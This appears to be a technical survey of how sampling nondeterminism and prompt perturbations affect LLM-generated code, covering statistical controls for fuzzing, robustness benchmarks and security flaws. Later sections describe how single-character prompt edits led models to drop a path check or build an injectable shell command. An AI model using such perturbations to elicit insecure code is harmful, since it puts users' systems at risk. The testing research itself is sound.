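The most obvious cause is sampling. Each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so one early difference can lead to a different program. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from a coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. Two runs on the same task began with 93 identical tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

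Both runs used temperature zero, at which the software should always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models' outputs still vary at this setting. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is picked. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the variation comes mainly from changes in server load, which change the batch size. msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* recounts one of the lab's tests, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs.

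An agent's run can also vary with the machine it works on. In the logs behind *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, some runs diverged because a test server had not finished starting, a command hit its 60-second limit or the system listed files in a different order.

### How often the verdict changes

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 problems to ChatGPT five times. At a temperature of 1, 39.63% of the HumanEval problems had at least one program that passed every test and at least one that failed every test. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the share of HumanEval problems with no test on which all five programs gave the same output from 47.56% to 18.29%. Of the 76 papers on code generation that the researchers read, only 21.1% took variation between runs into account.

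Those ChatGPT models are now old, and newer results depend heavily on the task. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment at temperature zero, but all of them were correct. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) generated three programs at temperature zero for each of 324 combinations of model and task, and the three verdicts differed for only two of those combinations.

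Results vary more for agents on longer tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. *WatchPoint* compared two identical runs at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. This figure overstates how often a task run on its own would change, because an agent that permanently fails a task forfeits all later tasks in the same project.

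For fuzzing, the most useful figure is how many tasks a system solves only some of the time. A small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 10 tasks every time, 35 some of the time and 83 never. If a tester used every task the agent solved at least once as a seed, 35 of the 45 seeds would be unreliable. *AgentLens* (2026) tested a stronger model five times on each of 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, 16 some of the time and one never.

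The total score can stay nearly the same while results on individual questions change between runs. The small agent solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in another. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 scored about 96% in each of three runs but produced the same number of valid test cases each time for only 33 of the 43 requirements. A fuzzer relies on the verdicts for individual questions, so a steady benchmark score does not ensure that its results are reliable.

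### How likely is a run of ten failures?

Suppose a system solves a question on 10% of its attempts, whatever the wording. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The other 65% of the time it succeeds at least once, and the question counts as solved under pass@10. So a question can easily enter the pool as "solved" and the system can then fail all ten attempts on a variant.

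Each new variant gives chance another opportunity. If the system solves a fraction *p* of attempts, the tester makes *n* attempts per variant and tries up to *m* variants, and the attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one variant fails every attempt}) = 1 - \left(1 - (1-p)^n\right)^m$$

Lyu and colleagues' fuzzer uses *n* = 10 and drops a question after selecting it 15 times. The table shows the results expected from chance alone under that rule.

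| Solve rate per attempt | Counts as solved under pass@10 | One variant fails all ten attempts | At least one of 3 variants does | At least one of 15 variants does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 35% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89% | 11% | 29% | 82% |
| 30% | 97% | 2.8% | 8% | 35% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

If the system solves a question 10% of the time, a "successful fuzz" is almost certain within 15 variants even if the wording has no effect. At a 50% solve rate, a successful fuzz by chance is very unlikely. So the rule works well for questions the system usually solves but is nearly useless for those it rarely solves.

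Lyu and colleagues made ten attempts per variant to keep occasional random failures from counting. They also ran the original questions ten times. But they mention no control for the fuzzing experiment in which unaltered questions went through the same search, with up to 15 rounds of ten attempts. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the reported drop of 7.9% to 83.3% is chance.

The largest drops are the most doubtful because they mostly come from systems that had solved few questions. Those systems probably had low solve rates, and the budget allowed up to 15 variants of each question. When a system had solved hundreds of questions, the fuzzer could try only about three variants of each, so a chance failure was less likely. The fuzzer already records how many of the ten attempts on each original question passed. If the researchers published those counts, readers could calculate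 how many failures to expect from chance.

Chance could also explain some of the repairs. If the unrepaired system solves a question in 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten more attempts.

### Seeds that passed by luck

Testers usually fuzz only the questions that a model has solved. But the model solved some of those by luck, and it will tend to do worse on them next time even if the tester changes nothing.

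Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions with a solve rate of 90% and 50 hard ones with a solve rate of 10%. One attempt at each yields about 45 easy and 5 hard passes, and these 50 questions become the seeds. On a second attempt with the same prompts, about 41 of the 50 pass. A tester who had reworded the prompts in between would report an 18% drop. In general, if question *i* has a solve rate of $p_i$, the expected pass rate of the selected seeds on a second attempt is

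$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This equals 100% only if the model always solves the questions that it can solve at all.

Choosing the best result biases the success rate upward, just as a fuzzer biases it downward by collecting unlucky failures. *Piloting Copilot and Codex* (Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues, 2022) reports that varying prompts and temperatures raised Codex's one-shot success rate from 22.44% to as much as 79.27%, but the best settings differed from one problem to the next. Picking the best of many tries for each problem will include lucky passes.

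To avoid the bias, a tester can choose the seeds with one set of attempts and measure their solve rates with another. Setting a minimum solve rate for seeds also helps, because with ten attempts per variant and up to 15 variants, a seed with a true solve rate above about 43% has less than a 5% chance of a false success.

### Control reruns and confirmation

The most direct remedy is to run the fuzzer again as a control, using an operator that returns each question unchanged and keeping the same number of attempts, limit on variants and stopping rule. Any "successes" in this run are due to chance. The control has to use the same search method because that method returns to questions that have produced poor answers, so it makes more attempts on questions the generator answers unreliably.

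The two runs should also happen under the same conditions. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the unaltered system ran in the same job queue as the versions under test. *Code Roulette* (2025) builds a control into its measure of sensitivity. It first generates many programs from the unaltered prompt, then measures how much the programs from altered prompts differ from that set.

A tester should also confirm each success with fresh attempts. This adds little compute, since only the successes need another run. If the solve rate is 30%, only 2.8% of false successes would still count as successes after ten more attempts. At 10%, 35% would, so the tester still needs to check the seed's own solve rate.

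*CREME* uses a simpler filter, keeping only variants that lower the pass rate by at least 0.3, on the grounds that smaller changes may be random. This threshold may be too low. If a model solves a task half the time regardless of wording, and the tester draws ten programs from each prompt, about 13% of harmless variants will meet the threshold by chance.

### Statistical tests

Fisher's exact test can show whether a variant's results differ from its seed's by more than chance would explain. It takes the total number of passes as given and calculates how often a random split between the two prompts would be at least as uneven. The variant in this table fails all ten attempts:

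| Passes on the seed, out of ten | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 1 | 100% |

At the usual 5% significance level, ten failures are convincing only if the seed passed at least five of its ten attempts. Those attempts must be separate from the ones the tester used to select the seed.

A fuzzer makes many such comparisons, and at the 5% level up to one in 20 harmless variants will look harmful. Sternfeld and colleagues made 18 small changes at every token, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 1,800 variants, and up to 90 could pass the test by chance. When they repeated their experiment at a temperature of 0.8, they drew ten programs from every original and altered prompt and applied Fisher's test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. This correction sorts the *M* probabilities from smallest to largest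 and finds the last position *i* where the probability is no larger than 0.05 × *i*/*M*. It accepts that result and all those before it, which limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%. Some changes still had a significant effect in every combination of model and programming language, so chance does not explain all the sensitivity to wording.

McNemar's test is better suited to a question about a whole set of seeds. It ignores the seeds with the same result under both conditions and asks whether the rest lean to one side. Suppose a tester fuzzes 100 seeds twice, once with reworded prompts and once with unchanged ones:

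| | Broken by unchanged prompts | Not broken by unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by reworded prompts | 12 | 18 |
| Not broken by reworded prompts | 6 | 64 |

Rewording broke 30 seeds and repetition alone broke 18, a difference of 12. The test uses only the 24 seeds that broke under one condition but not the other, 18 under rewording and 6 under repetition. If wording had no effect, each of these seeds would be equally likely to fall into either group. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then have a probability of about 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

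The test can also compare one attempt on each seed with one attempt on a single variant of it. But if the tester has kept only the seeds that passed and reuses those passes as the baseline, outcomes can only change from pass to fail, and the test will show an effect where there is none.

Confidence intervals should treat all the variants of one seed as a group, because those variants tend to pass or fail together. If 475 of 500 programs pass, the pass rate is 95%, and a formula that treats the programs as independent gives a margin of about 1.9 points. If the 500 programs came from 100 seeds with five variants each, and the 25 failures are all the variants of five seeds, the margin is about 4.3 points. A simple way to calculate this interval is to draw seeds at random with replacement, take each one with all its variants, recompute the pass rate, and repeat thousands of times.

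In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two system prompts that differed only in the agent's name. On ten tasks with eight attempts each, the two agents scored 0.988 and 0.793 on a measure equivalent to pass@5. Because the attempts are grouped by task, the 80 attempts per agent are weaker evidence of a large wording effect than they seem. Two tasks that went from reliably solved to never solved would account for nearly the whole gap.

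The right margin also depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to predict how much the score would change on a rerun of the same tasks, only the variation within each task matters, and this is zero for tasks that always or never pass. *Contain, Conform, Compare* puts this margin at 1.01 points, compared with 1.75 from the formula that treats all attempts as independent. A claim about programming tasks in general must also account for the choice of tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026), which ran several models three times on 32 web applications, states that its margins leave this out.

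Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-percentage-point difference takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes about 36.

### What greedy decoding solves

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) seems to avoid most of this work. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one program per prompt is enough, and any change in the verdict must come from the change in wording. In Sternfeld's check, 2 of 324 cases varied, so the assumption of identical answers can be nearly true for short programs.

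However, a variant that fails may not be harder than the original prompt. If a model solves a question half the time when sampling, its greedy answer follows just one of many possible paths, and adding a blank line may move it to another. The blank line can therefore cause a failure without making the task harder, and a different trivial edit might turn a failure into a pass. Trying ten variants is then much like drawing ten samples, and a worst-case score gets worse as variants are added even if none of them is harder. To find out whether a wording is harder, the tester has to sample several programs from both the original prompt and the variant and compare the solve rates.

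Greedy results may also not apply to the settings people use. DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, although another, Devstral-2, scored about the same at zero as at its usual setting. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) found that ChatGPT's overall success rate barely changed, from 36.4% at temperature zero to 37.7% at 2. But at a low temperature, the model could fail a fairly simple task in all ten attempts by repeating the same mistakes, so ten greedy failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't solve a task than ten independent ones.

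Many current models do not offer temperature zero. *PerfArena* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accept only the default temperature for their reasoning models, and that the services for Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (in its default thinking mode) ignore the setting. Of the models in that study, only Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash ran at temperature zero.

Testers who run an open model on their own machines can make its output fully repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that keeps results independent of batch size, with an average slowdown of 34.35%. The software can also repeat the random draws at higher temperatures. This lets another researcher reproduce a reported failure exactly, but it also reproduces failures that first occurred by chance.

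## How often do perturbed prompts lead to code that does not work?

Models usually solve somewhat fewer problems when their prompts are altered, but the size of the drop varies enormously between experiments. *NLPerturbator* (2024), a study of natural variations in how people word requests, reported average drops of 4.8% to 6.1% and a worst case of 21.2%. Newer results range from no drop to almost total failure. Much of this variation seems to come from how heavily the researchers altered the prompts and whether they damaged the code inside them.

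Most of the evidence concerns Python, but the problem affects other languages too. Under the strict rule, QwenCode lost about half its score on Rabbi and colleagues' Java problems. In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added typos to HumanEval prompts in three languages and gave them to DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small open model. Its score fell from 64.0% to 53.0% in Python, from 55.9% to 52.8% in JavaScript and from 44.7% to 40.4% in C++. The JavaScript and C++ losses amount to about five and seven problems, too few to rank the languages.

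### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Yang and colleagues also tested four commercial models on the Python version of HumanEval. They made three altered versions of the benchmark, one with keyboard typos, one with synonyms (such as "sequent" for "consecutive"), and one with paraphrases by a large Qwen model. The table converts the models' pass rates into the number of problems solved out of 164.

| Model | Original | Typos | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
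|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 150 | 140 | 138 | 148 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 144 | 152 | 158 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 160 | 148 | 148 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 161 | 156 | 160 | 155 |

With typos in the prompt, GPT-5 lost a tenth of its original score, a larger share than GPT-4o lost, so a newer model is not necessarily less sensitive. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

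Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5's net loss of 16 problems. The model failed only four of the original prompts, so at most four problems could have changed from fail to pass. Even with all four, McNemar's test gives a probability below 0.2% that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The evidence is weaker for Claude. If no problems changed from fail to pass, the probability is about 6% for its typo result and 3% for its paraphrase result. Any such changes would raise both probabilities.

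The typos were also heavy, changing the equivalent of 13% of the characters in a prompt and affecting 35% of the words. Few people mistype that often. Some typos may have made the request impossible to meet. Yang and colleagues told the paraphrasing model to leave variable names and worked examples alone, but they don't describe protecting these from typos or synonyms. If a typo changes the function's name, the unit tests may call a function that the program doesn't contain.

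### When the noise reaches the code

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses in *Brittlebench*. They tested two open models on HumanEval with three groups of prompt changes. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words such as "the", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Added text gives the model a persona or makes an emotional appeal.

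| Alteration | Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Word-level changes | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Padding | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Added text | 17.8% | 40.2% |

Almost none of the generated programs worked after word-level changes to the prompts, but the models had not necessarily misunderstood the task. One program contained the line `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which is the right way to get the decimal part of a number, but Python cannot run it because of the stray spaces. HumanEval prompts consist partly of code, and the models copied the noise into their programs.

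The scores are also evidence of broken code. A score of 0.92% on 164 problems is one and a half problems, so it must be an average over several alterations. Romanou and colleagues used six word-level alterations on their multiple-choice benchmarks. If they used the same six here, each must have severely lowered Qwen-32B's score, because the average would have been above 6% if even one had left it intact. That includes adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the multiple-choice questions by only 0.2 points. The collapse is a real failure for anyone who pastes damaged code into a prompt, but it reveals little about sensitivity to wording. A developer would also notice it immediately, because the program won't start.

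The researchers checked whether the alterations preserved the meaning. A language model judged samples from every benchmark, three experts labelled some of the riskier cases, and 99.8% of the judged prompts kept all the crucial information. But a prompt can pass this kind of check even if its code no longer runs, because a person can easily read "numbe r" as "number", while a Python interpreter parses it as two names.

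Even the scores on unaltered prompts are surprisingly low. Yang and colleagues measured 94.5% on HumanEval for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model of similar size from the same family as Qwen-32B. The models differ, but a gap of 57 points suggests that something about the test setup, such as the expected answer format, was causing failures even before the prompts were perturbed.

None of the three groups of alterations raised either model's HumanEval score, though some raised scores on other tasks. Adding text raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but lowered its score on HumanEval. Results from mathematics or multiple-choice tests are therefore a poor guide to how alterations affect code generation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

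### Typos, paraphrases and added text

Yang and colleagues tested six open models, with 1.3 to 235 billion parameters, on HumanEval, MBPP and 180 problems from the coding website LeetCode. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, calculated from their results for each model.

| Benchmark | Typos | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.7 | 10.3 | 19.2 |
| LeetCode | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
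| MBPP | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Typos did slightly more harm than synonyms on all three benchmarks. Paraphrases did the least harm on LeetCode and MBPP but the most on HumanEval, where the result looks suspicious. Three Qwen models had solved 150, 152 and 155 of the original problems, and each solved exactly 114 of the paraphrased ones. The four commercial models each solved at least 148 of the paraphrased problems, so if they received the same prompts, nearly all of those prompts still described the task. A shared technical fault would explain the identical scores better than three models misinterpreting the same number of prompts. Some paraphrases may have led the Qwen models to answer in a form that the test software couldn't use.

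Without that result, paraphrases look fairly harmless, although they change far more of the text than typos do. Romanou and colleagues found the same when they tested open models on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4o's paraphrases often raised scores slightly. The researchers suggest that a language model may make a question easier by standardizing its wording. If so, these tests may underestimate the effect of a person's clumsy rewording.

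The size of an edit and its embedding similarity to the original prompt are both poor predictors of how much scores fall. MBPP prompts are very short, and the paraphrases expanded them so much that the edits came to more than five times the original length. These paraphrases had an average similarity of only 0.76 to the originals, but scores fell by just 2.1 points. The HumanEval paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.95, and scores fell by 19.2 points.

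Added text has no consistent effect either. In *Brittlebench*, it lowered Qwen-32B's HumanEval score by about half and Llama-3.3-70B's by about 15%. Padding lowered Llama's score more (23%) than Qwen's (18%). A tester who tries only one kind of alteration could easily rank the two models wrongly.

Combining alterations lowers the score more than any single alteration does, but by less than the sum of their separate losses. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B lost 11.0 points on HumanEval from typos, 9.7 from synonyms and 7.9 from paraphrases. If these losses added up, its score would fall from 64.0% to 35.4%. When Yang and colleagues applied all three alterations to the same prompts, the model scored 47.0%. The alterations must often have made the model fail the same problems, as in ReCode.

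### Longer and harder tasks

HumanEval scores may have fallen the most in the table because the typos changed more of each prompt, not because the problems are more fragile. The researchers' typos changed 13% of the characters in HumanEval prompts, 6% in LeetCode prompts and 4% in MBPP prompts. On average, they lowered the six open models' scores by about 15%, 10% and 6% of their original values, respectively. To measure the effect of the task itself, a tester would have to alter the same proportion of every prompt.

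Individual models don't show a clear effect of difficulty either. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 15% of its LeetCode score to typos and 13% of its HumanEval score, although the LeetCode prompts had half as much noise, which suggests that typos do more harm on harder problems. Qwen3-Coder-30B doesn't fit that pattern, since it lost only 2% on LeetCode and 13% on HumanEval.

Percentage drops are unstable on very hard tasks because models solve so few of them to begin with. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved ten of the 180 LeetCode problems from the original prompts and six from the prompts with typos, so its 40% drop amounts to four problems. The largest drops that Lyu and colleagues reported for multi-agent systems are unstable for the same reason.

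A longer prompt could make a perturbation either less or more likely to lead to code that does not work. Long descriptions often repeat themselves or include worked examples, so a model can recover the meaning of a garbled word from the rest, but they also contain more conditions for the model to overlook. None of these experiments varied length while holding difficulty and noise constant, so they cannot separate the two effects.

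### Which results can be compared

The four commercial models' scores can be compared with one another because the models attempted the same problems under the same three alterations. They can't be compared directly with the scores of QwenCode, which had to pass five variants of the same alteration, or with the *Brittlebench* scores, which average over several alterations.

A rough conversion to a worst-case drop is possible in one case, using Yang and colleagues' results. Of 164 problems, GPT-5 failed 20 with typos, 12 with synonyms and 6 with paraphrases. It could therefore solve at most 144 problems under all three alterations, or 126 if the failures were all on different problems. That is a drop of between 10% and 21% from 160. The same method gives a drop of between 4% and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

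On HumanEval, typos cost GPT-5 9.8 points and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B 11.0 points, but these similar losses are 10% and 17% of the models' original scores.

### Cleaning the prompt, reasoning and running the code

Correcting a perturbed prompt before a model writes code can either help or hurt. Yang and colleagues used a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters to correct prompts for three smaller models. On HumanEval prompts with typos, this raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score from 62.8% to 67.1% but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 79.9% to 74.4%. On paraphrased prompts, it lowered scores by 12.6 points on average. A correcting model can delete a condition or invent a new one. In one case, a score on MBPP fell from 46.6% to 0.2%, probably because the corrected prompts were badly formatted.

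Reasoning before answering slightly reduces the effect of perturbed prompts, at least on multiple-choice questions. Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned step by step. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison on code.

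Running the program and correcting it gives the model information that the prompt may have obscured. Weiss and colleagues studied a C-to-Rust system that does this by asking the model to repair any fault its checks find. Success depended heavily on the choice of model without this feedback. Adding it reduced the differences between models, both on the original C code and on versions the researchers had altered without changing its behaviour. The altered versions sometimes improved the results by giving the system more varied attempts.

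However, code translation has an unusually good oracle, because the original program shows what the new one should do for any input. There is no such program when someone describes a new function in English. Lyu and colleagues' multi-agent systems also ran and corrected their code, but they still failed many problems they had previously solved when the prompts were reworded.

### Training on altered prompts

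Developers can also train a model on altered prompts so that it handles them better. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues took 30,087 programming requests with answers and altered the requests using typos, synonyms, changes of tense and other methods. They used five open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision. They trained each of these six versions on 33 training sets, which produced 198 trained models.

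Training usually reduced relative degradation by about 4% to 6% and lowered pass@1 by 1% to 3%. Robustness improved most in models that had been fragile to begin with. Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many prompts are altered. Suppose a model solves 60% of clean prompts and 51% of altered ones, a relative degradation of 15%. If training lowers the clean score to 59% and the degradation to 10%, the model solves about 53% of altered prompts. It then does better overall only if roughly a third or more of its prompts are altered. If the clean score instead falls to 57%, with the same 10% degradation, the score on altered prompts barely changes.

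Liu and colleagues tested the models trained on a single alteration only on clean prompts and on alterations at the same level, such as typos after training on changes of case. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on noise at one level protects against noise at another.

Some of the test prompts may also be unfair. One HumanEval problem asks whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a given threshold. The researchers' altered version asks the model to check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold," which could mean every pair. The worked examples in the prompt show which meaning is intended, but a model that relied on the sentence alone could fail.

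Yang and colleagues propose a training method that needs neither clean prompts nor correct answers. The model cleans up an altered prompt and writes 64 programs from the result. Software groups the programs by structure, ignoring variable names, and takes one program from the largest group as the target. Training then rewards the model for writing similar programs from the altered prompt. The target is often wrong. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on HumanEval prompts with typos, it passed the tests only 54.3% of the time.

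Scores on altered prompts rose by an average of 3.0 to 4.0 points for the three models they trained, but much of this may be general improvement. When they applied the method to clean prompts, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B gained 3.2 points on average. On HumanEval, the gap between its scores on clean prompts and on those with typos was 11.0 points before training and 11.6 after, though the gap for paraphrases shrank from 7.9 points to 4.9. The benefit carried over only weakly to new problems. After training on altered HumanEval prompts, the model solved two or three more of the 180 LeetCode problems, depending on the alteration.

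## How often do perturbed prompts lead to insecure code?

Language models often write insecure code even from unaltered prompts. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) used static rules to scan programs from real ChatGPT conversations of 2023 and 2024. About 15% of the C and C++ programs contained a function that easily leads to memory errors. About a fifth of the conversations that involved hash functions broke at least one rule, mostly by using an outdated algorithm such as MD5. Some of these matches may be harmless, as with any static analyser. Still, a tester looking for security flaws will find many seeds that lead to vulnerable programs without being altered.

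Rewording prompts hardly changes the average share of vulnerable programs, but altering a single character in a prompt can turn a particular program from secure to vulnerable. How much rewording adds to the risk therefore depends on whether the tester counts the average share or changes in individual programs.

### Changing one character

Sternfeld and colleagues tested small prompt alterations on CWEval, a benchmark of 108 short tasks in five programming languages. Each task carries the risk of a particular flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. One set of tests checks whether the program works, and another checks whether it has the flaw. Because these tests run the program, they avoid many of the errors that static analysers make.

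Sternfeld and colleagues made 18 alterations at every token. Six replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six swapped the whole token for one that the model represents with similar numbers. None of the alterations added a request for insecure code. The researchers don't report checking whether the variants kept the original prompt's meaning, and some probably didn't. For example, a random letter in a worked example can make the example contradict the description.

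The table gives results for the original prompts. The first figure in each cell is the share of programs that worked, and the second is the share that worked and were secure.

| Language | CodeLlama 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 76% / 40% | 83% / 39% | 88% / 56% |
| JavaScript | 49% / 26% | 65% / 39% | 61% / 44% |
| C++ | 41% / 19% | 54% / 22% | 71% / 52% |
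| Go | 40% / 14% | 37% / 16% | 63% / 39% |
| C | 15% / 10% | 50% / 22% | 62% / 33% |

Even Qwen3-Coder, the strongest of the three, left a flaw in 36% of its working Python programs.

Altering a prompt sometimes fixed a bad program, but it was more likely to spoil a good one, especially with CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. In Python, many tasks were sensitive to some alteration, but only a small share of each task's variants changed the result. In Go, fewer tasks were sensitive, but many of the variants of those tasks changed the result. In an additional test, gpt-oss with 120 billion parameters was more fragile than Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion, so a larger model was not always steadier.

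Sternfeld and colleagues count a task as affected if at least ten variants change the result. For prompts averaging 100 to 146 tokens, ten is about 0.4% to 0.6% of the variants. A large share of tasks can therefore be affected even if a typical typo is harmless.

One Python task is to unpack an archive into a given folder. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote code that checks whether each file would end up inside that folder. Without this check, an archive can place a file elsewhere on the machine and overwrite something important. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check. The new code still unpacks ordinary archives correctly, so a developer could easily miss the flaw.

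The original program isn't completely safe either, although the benchmark counted it as secure. It compares the two paths character by character, so a check for a folder called `data` would also let through a file meant for a neighbouring folder called `data2`.

In one C++ task, the program has to list the contents of a folder that the user names. Qwen3-Coder's original code safely passed the name to the listing command as a separate argument. After Sternfeld and colleagues changed "path" to "LotY" in the prompt, the model wrote code that inserted the name into a shell command, which let a user run extra commands on the machine. They suggest that the change removed a hint that the name was untrustworthy. This is doubtful, because the altered prompt still described the folder as "user-provided" in two places.

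Some alterations improved security. One Python task is to add a user ID to a web address. Qwen3-Coder's original program accepted any ID, but when the researchers altered the words "user ID" or the sample value `aBc123`, the model often added a check that the ID contained only letters and digits.

On average, alterations did the most harm in the middle of the prompt. At most sensitive tokens, only a few of the 18 alterations changed the result, so the exact change mattered as well as its position. If two of the 18 alterations of a token are harmful, a fuzzer that tries one at random has only an 11% chance of finding the problem.

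### Predicting a vulnerability before the model writes any code

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token. Sternfeld and colleagues tested whether these numbers could be used to predict vulnerabilities before the model writes any code. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on one layer's numbers for the last token of the prompt to predict whether the resulting program would both work and be secure. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and task, using 80% of the variants, and tested it on the rest. They left out combinations in which fewer than 10% of the variants changed the result.

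The probe's average area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.70 for each model. AUC measures accuracy as the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen good program higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The probes did better on weaknesses in how a program handles input, such as failing to check a file path, than on weaknesses that come from one unsafe setting, such as a weak encryption algorithm. The average AUC was 0.753 for the nine input-handling weaknesses and 0.674 for the nine unsafe settings. The researchers suggest that the overall structure of a function, including any extra checks, is determined early in generation, while a setting is determined only when the model reaches that point in the code. The exceptions partly fit this idea. For example, secure AES encryption requires several additional statements, and its AUC of 0.761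 was the highest in the settings group.

The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.009, but Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the weaknesses into those groups by hand. If they had already seen the scores, that p-value is too low. As a better test, they propose training probes on activations recorded while the model writes the code. If the explanation is right, these probes should predict unsafe settings much better and input flaws about as well as before.

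A fuzzer could use a probe to rank variants and generate code only from the most suspicious ones. However, the researchers trained and tested each probe on variants of the same task, so the results don't show that a probe would work on a new task. The probe also predicts function and security together, so a low score may mean that the program is broken rather than insecure.

### Vague prompts and reworded prompts

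People also write prompts that are clean but vague. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind ReCode, wrote prompts for 165 Python tasks at four levels of quality. The best prompts gave precise inputs, outputs and rules, as an expert engineer would. The worst resembled a novice's, leaving out most details and sometimes contradicting themselves. None of the prompts mentioned security. The researchers also made two variants of every prompt, one with different words and sentence structure and the other with the information in a different order. Both were meant to keep the prompt's meaning and level of quality.

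They gave the prompts to ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Software checked each working program against an expert-written checklist for the relevant weakness, and counted the program as vulnerable if the software detected a flaw with a confidence above 0.9. The table shows the share of working programs counted as vulnerable in six of the eight weakness categories. The last row is the simple average over all eight.

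| Category | Precise prompt | Precise, new words | Precise, new order | Vaguest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling | 23.1% | 21.1% | 20.9% | 58.6% |
| Access control | 13.6% | 12.4% | 13.7% | 49.8% |
| Resource handling | 18.4% | 23.7% | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| Encryption and other protections | 31.9% | 31.3% | 32.2% | 38.0% |
| Injection | 31.3% | 32.7% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| Calculation | 4.8% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
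| Average of all eight | 18.6% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 33.8% |

Vague prompts raised the average by about 15 percentage points, while rewording or reordering the precise prompts raised it by less than one. Across all levels and categories, the largest difference between an original prompt and its variants was about 5.6 points, with some variants higher than the original and others lower.

Vagueness mainly affected tasks where security depends on covering every case, such as deciding who may open a record. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model given little guidance writes the simplest code, which often lacks the necessary checks. For injection flaws, the rate did not rise steadily with vagueness and was lowest, at 27.1%, at the second-vaguest level.

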